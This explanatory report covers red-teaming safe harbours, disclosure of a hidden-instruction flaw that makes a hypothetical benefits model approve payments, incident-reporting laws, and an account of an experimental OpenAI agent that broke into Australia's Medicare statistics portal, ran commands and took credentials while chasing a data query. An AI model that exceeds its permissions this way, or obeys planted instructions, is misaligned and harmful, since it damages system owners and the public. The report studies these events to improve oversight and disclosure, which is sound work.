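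*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' reports on their own tests are often impossible to reproduce, and that companies choose which outsiders to invite. But it also points out that companies rarely grant the deep access that rigorous research needs, such as access to a version of the model that does not change during the study. An independent researcher who searches for a backdoor through the ordinary interface and finds none has therefore learned very little about whether one exists.

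The benefits office could divide the testing. The provider would search its model for backdoors while an independent assessor watched, and a hired firm would attack a full copy of the office's system. The ethics board should choose the firm and receive its report directly, because a firm that depends on the head of the office for its next contract may understate the problems it finds. A public institute could test the underlying model once for every office that uses it.

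### Legal risks for outside researchers

A researcher who tests a company's model without permission may break its terms of service. The company can then close the researcher's account, which may also end that person's other work with the model. Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that leading developers' terms prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models. To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works.

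In the United States, a company could also sue a researcher under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under copyright law if the researcher got around a technical protection. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

It is hard to tell how much research these risks prevent. Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with people who did such research, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred.

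"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also tries not to suspend their accounts, and offers an appeal if it does. In return, researchers report flaws promptly, avoid harming users, and stop testing if they come across other people's data. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers, so that the company does not decide who tests its systems.

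Companies may object that criminals would call themselves researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem, because it protects only those who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user intends.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it authorises good-faith testing and promises not to take legal action over that testing. CyberScoop reports that the safe harbour also covers research into unintended behaviour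 that affects security. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began accepting reports of serious safety and abuse risks that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense.

These measures are voluntary, and a provider can waive only its own claims. A researcher who sent the benefits office an invented application to test the model could still be accused of fraud, whatever the provider had promised. The office would need to publish its own rules and offer a test system with payments disconnected.

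### From private report to publication

In coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it before disclosing it publicly. Suppose a researcher discovers a hidden instruction that makes the office's test system answer "pay". The report should contain the exact document, the date and the number of attempts, and go to an address that someone checks every day.

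The office then tries to confirm the flaw. If the instruction works only 6 per cent of the time, ten attempts may well all fail, and the office might wrongly dismiss the report. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of missing the flaw is about 5 per cent.

To fix the flaw, the office might next block the instruction and lower the amount that the model can pay out, then ask the researcher to try variations of the instruction. The researcher and the office then publish an account of the flaw and the fix. Researchers usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days according to Longpre and colleagues. A fixed date gives the office time to act but prevents it from postponing publication indefinitely.

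This procedure works best if one organisation can repair the flaw. But a hidden instruction may work on several companies' models, like the attack that succeeded against nine models in Gray Swan's competition. The researcher then has to tell several providers, who have to warn the offices that use their models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to everyone who might be affected. Wider distribution helps more defenders but also makes a leak more likely.

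If there is no patch, the 90 days cannot serve their usual purpose, but the office can still use them to restrict the model's permissions. Waiting longer after that may achieve little. Whether to publish the working instruction depends on what readers can do with it. Suppose fraudsters make 100 attempts a year across all offices and six succeed. If publication triples the attempts but helps the offices cut the success rate from 6 to 1 per cent, only three succeed. If the offices still cannot block the instruction, 18 of the 300 attempts succeed.

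Publication also lets researchers check the claim and buyers compare products. Secrecy may not keep the instruction from criminals, who can find it independently. For a flaw with no patch, a reasonable compromise is to publish the type of attack, the success rate and the ways to limit the damage, but give the exact instruction only to providers, affected offices and regulators. There is much less reason to withhold the instruction if criminals are already using it widely.

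### What different readers need

Applicants need to know that a model sorts their claims, how often it makes mistakes on documents like theirs, how long they may have to wait and who can correct an error. If an attack delayed a household's money, the office should tell that household and pay it at once. It should not blame the landlord until an investigation has ruled out an innocent cause, such as leftover text in a template.

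Ethics reviewers need the full threat model, the results for each group, the protective measures the office rejected, and a list of threats that nobody tested. They usually don't need the exact wording of a successful attack. They should hear from the testers directly, because a summary by the head of the office might leave out a disagreement.

A regulator needs enough material to repeat the tests, including the attack documents, the model version and the logs. It also needs to know how many documents the office searched.

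### Reporting duties in Europe and California

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the reporting deadlines range from two to 15 days.

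The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices on the EU market. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
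| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report later |
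| California | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available. The final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notice.

Article 73 officially applies from 2 August 2026, but the postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 may mean it does not yet bind an office like this one. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

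The invented office's 12 successful attacks in 200 tests would not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because they harmed nobody. A single fraud of 5,000 euros probably would not count either. If the model delayed the claims of people with translated documents so often that this amounted to unlawful discrimination, the office might have to report it. A regulator would therefore learn little from the Act's reporting duty about how often people try hidden instructions, so a specific rule for benefits offices would still be useful.

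None of these duties clearly covers an unreleased model that breaks into someone else's website during a test, as happened in Australia in June 2026.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had difficulty finding the figure, and on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare.

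According to the company's later statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the server. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it reviewed earlier training and tests after another incident in July, in which its models accessed the AI platform Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July, seven weeks before anyone told the government that one of its websites was affected. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament to reconstruct what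 followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
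| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

The email was also wrong or incomplete. It reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to replace the credentials. Reporting rules should therefore require companies to correct an early notice as soon as they learn more.

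In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of the first notice "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures for malicious attacks were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident.

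Earlier notice could have shortened the time during which someone else might have used the same vulnerability, though it could not have prevented the break-in. If OpenAI had reported within 24 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have known 28 days sooner. A 15-day deadline would have given it 14 days' more notice. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, so better monitoring of the agent while it worked could have made a bigger difference than any reporting deadline.

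The choice of recipient also mattered. Services Australia's security team confirmed the vulnerability a day after it began checking, but the email had gone unread for almost 36 hours and was then left over a weekend. A call to a national emergency contact might have brought in senior officials more than a week earlier.

Earlier notice could have helped other agencies too. OpenAI's review found activity on the websites of three more Australian public bodies. In one case, agents had used an exposed access key to query the Victorian health department's reporting system. With notice in August, the department could have decided sooner whether to disable the key.

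There is no public evidence that anyone else exploited the delay. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information taken from the Medicare portal has since been made public. The delay exposed Australians to a risk that may never have turned into harm, but it was still a serious failure because Services Australia could not protect itself against a danger that only OpenAI knew about.

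On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory AI safety reporting with a deadline. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers will have to notify the government quickly of serious incidents and let outside experts test their systems, and that a new regulator will be able to impose large fines. ABC News adds that reportable incidents would include behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions, even without an attacker. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

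Australian law requires organisations to report, as soon as practicable, any data breach likely to cause serious harm to the people concerned. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator. The agency had known about 117 of them (71 per cent) for at least 50 days before reporting them. A duty to report AI incidents could fail in the same way if it has no fixed deadline or nobody enforces it.

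### When to repeat the analysis

An analysis describes one version of a system under particular conditions. The benefits office should therefore decide in advance which changes require new tests, and make someone responsible for noticing those changes.

| Change | Example at the office | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yearly retraining, or the provider replaces the underlying model | Attack tests, error rates by group, comparison with the old version |
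| Data source | The office adds another office's past cases to its training data | Checks on the origin of the data, poisoning tests |
| Permission | The model may pay 5,000 euros instead of 2,000 | Threat model, expected losses, ethical assessment |
| User group | A new benefit brings in many students | List of affected people, error rates for students |
| Known attack | Someone publishes an instruction that works on a similar model | Tests with that instruction and variations, immediately |

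Some changes, such as a higher payment limit, increase the possible loss without affecting the attack success rate. An office that retests only when the model changes would miss them.

If the provider runs the model on its own computers, the contract should require notice of any change and let the office keep using the old version until it finishes testing the new one. If a published attack makes waiting dangerous, the office can send all applications to caseworkers in the meantime, though it would have to prioritize households with rent due soon.

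After an update, testers should repeat the old attacks and also adapt them to the new version. They should not treat a drop in successful attacks as progress if it could easily be due to chance. Suppose 12 of 200 attempts succeeded before the update and seven of 200 afterwards. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four even if the two versions were equally vulnerable, assuming the attempts were independent. The office should also set an expiry date for the analysis, perhaps one year, because attackers can improve and applicants' documents can change without the office noticing.

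### Judging whether an analysis can support a decision

A reader without technical training can ask the following questions. An analysis that leaves some of them unanswered may still support a limited decision, such as a trial in which caseworkers approve every payment, but not a decision that depends on a missing answer.

- Did the testers examine the version of the whole system that people will use, with its real permissions?
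- Does the analysis name the people who would bear each harm, including those who never use the system?
- Did the testers adapt their attacks, and does the report give the number of attempts and of different attack ideas?
- Did anyone look for failures without an attacker and measure errors separately for the groups most likely to suffer them?
- Can the reader tell measured figures from estimates and guesses?
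- Does the report list the threats that nobody tested, and explain why?
- Who chose and paid the testers, and could that person change the report?
- Which results would have led the office to restrict or reject the system?
- On what date, or after what changes, does the analysis expire?
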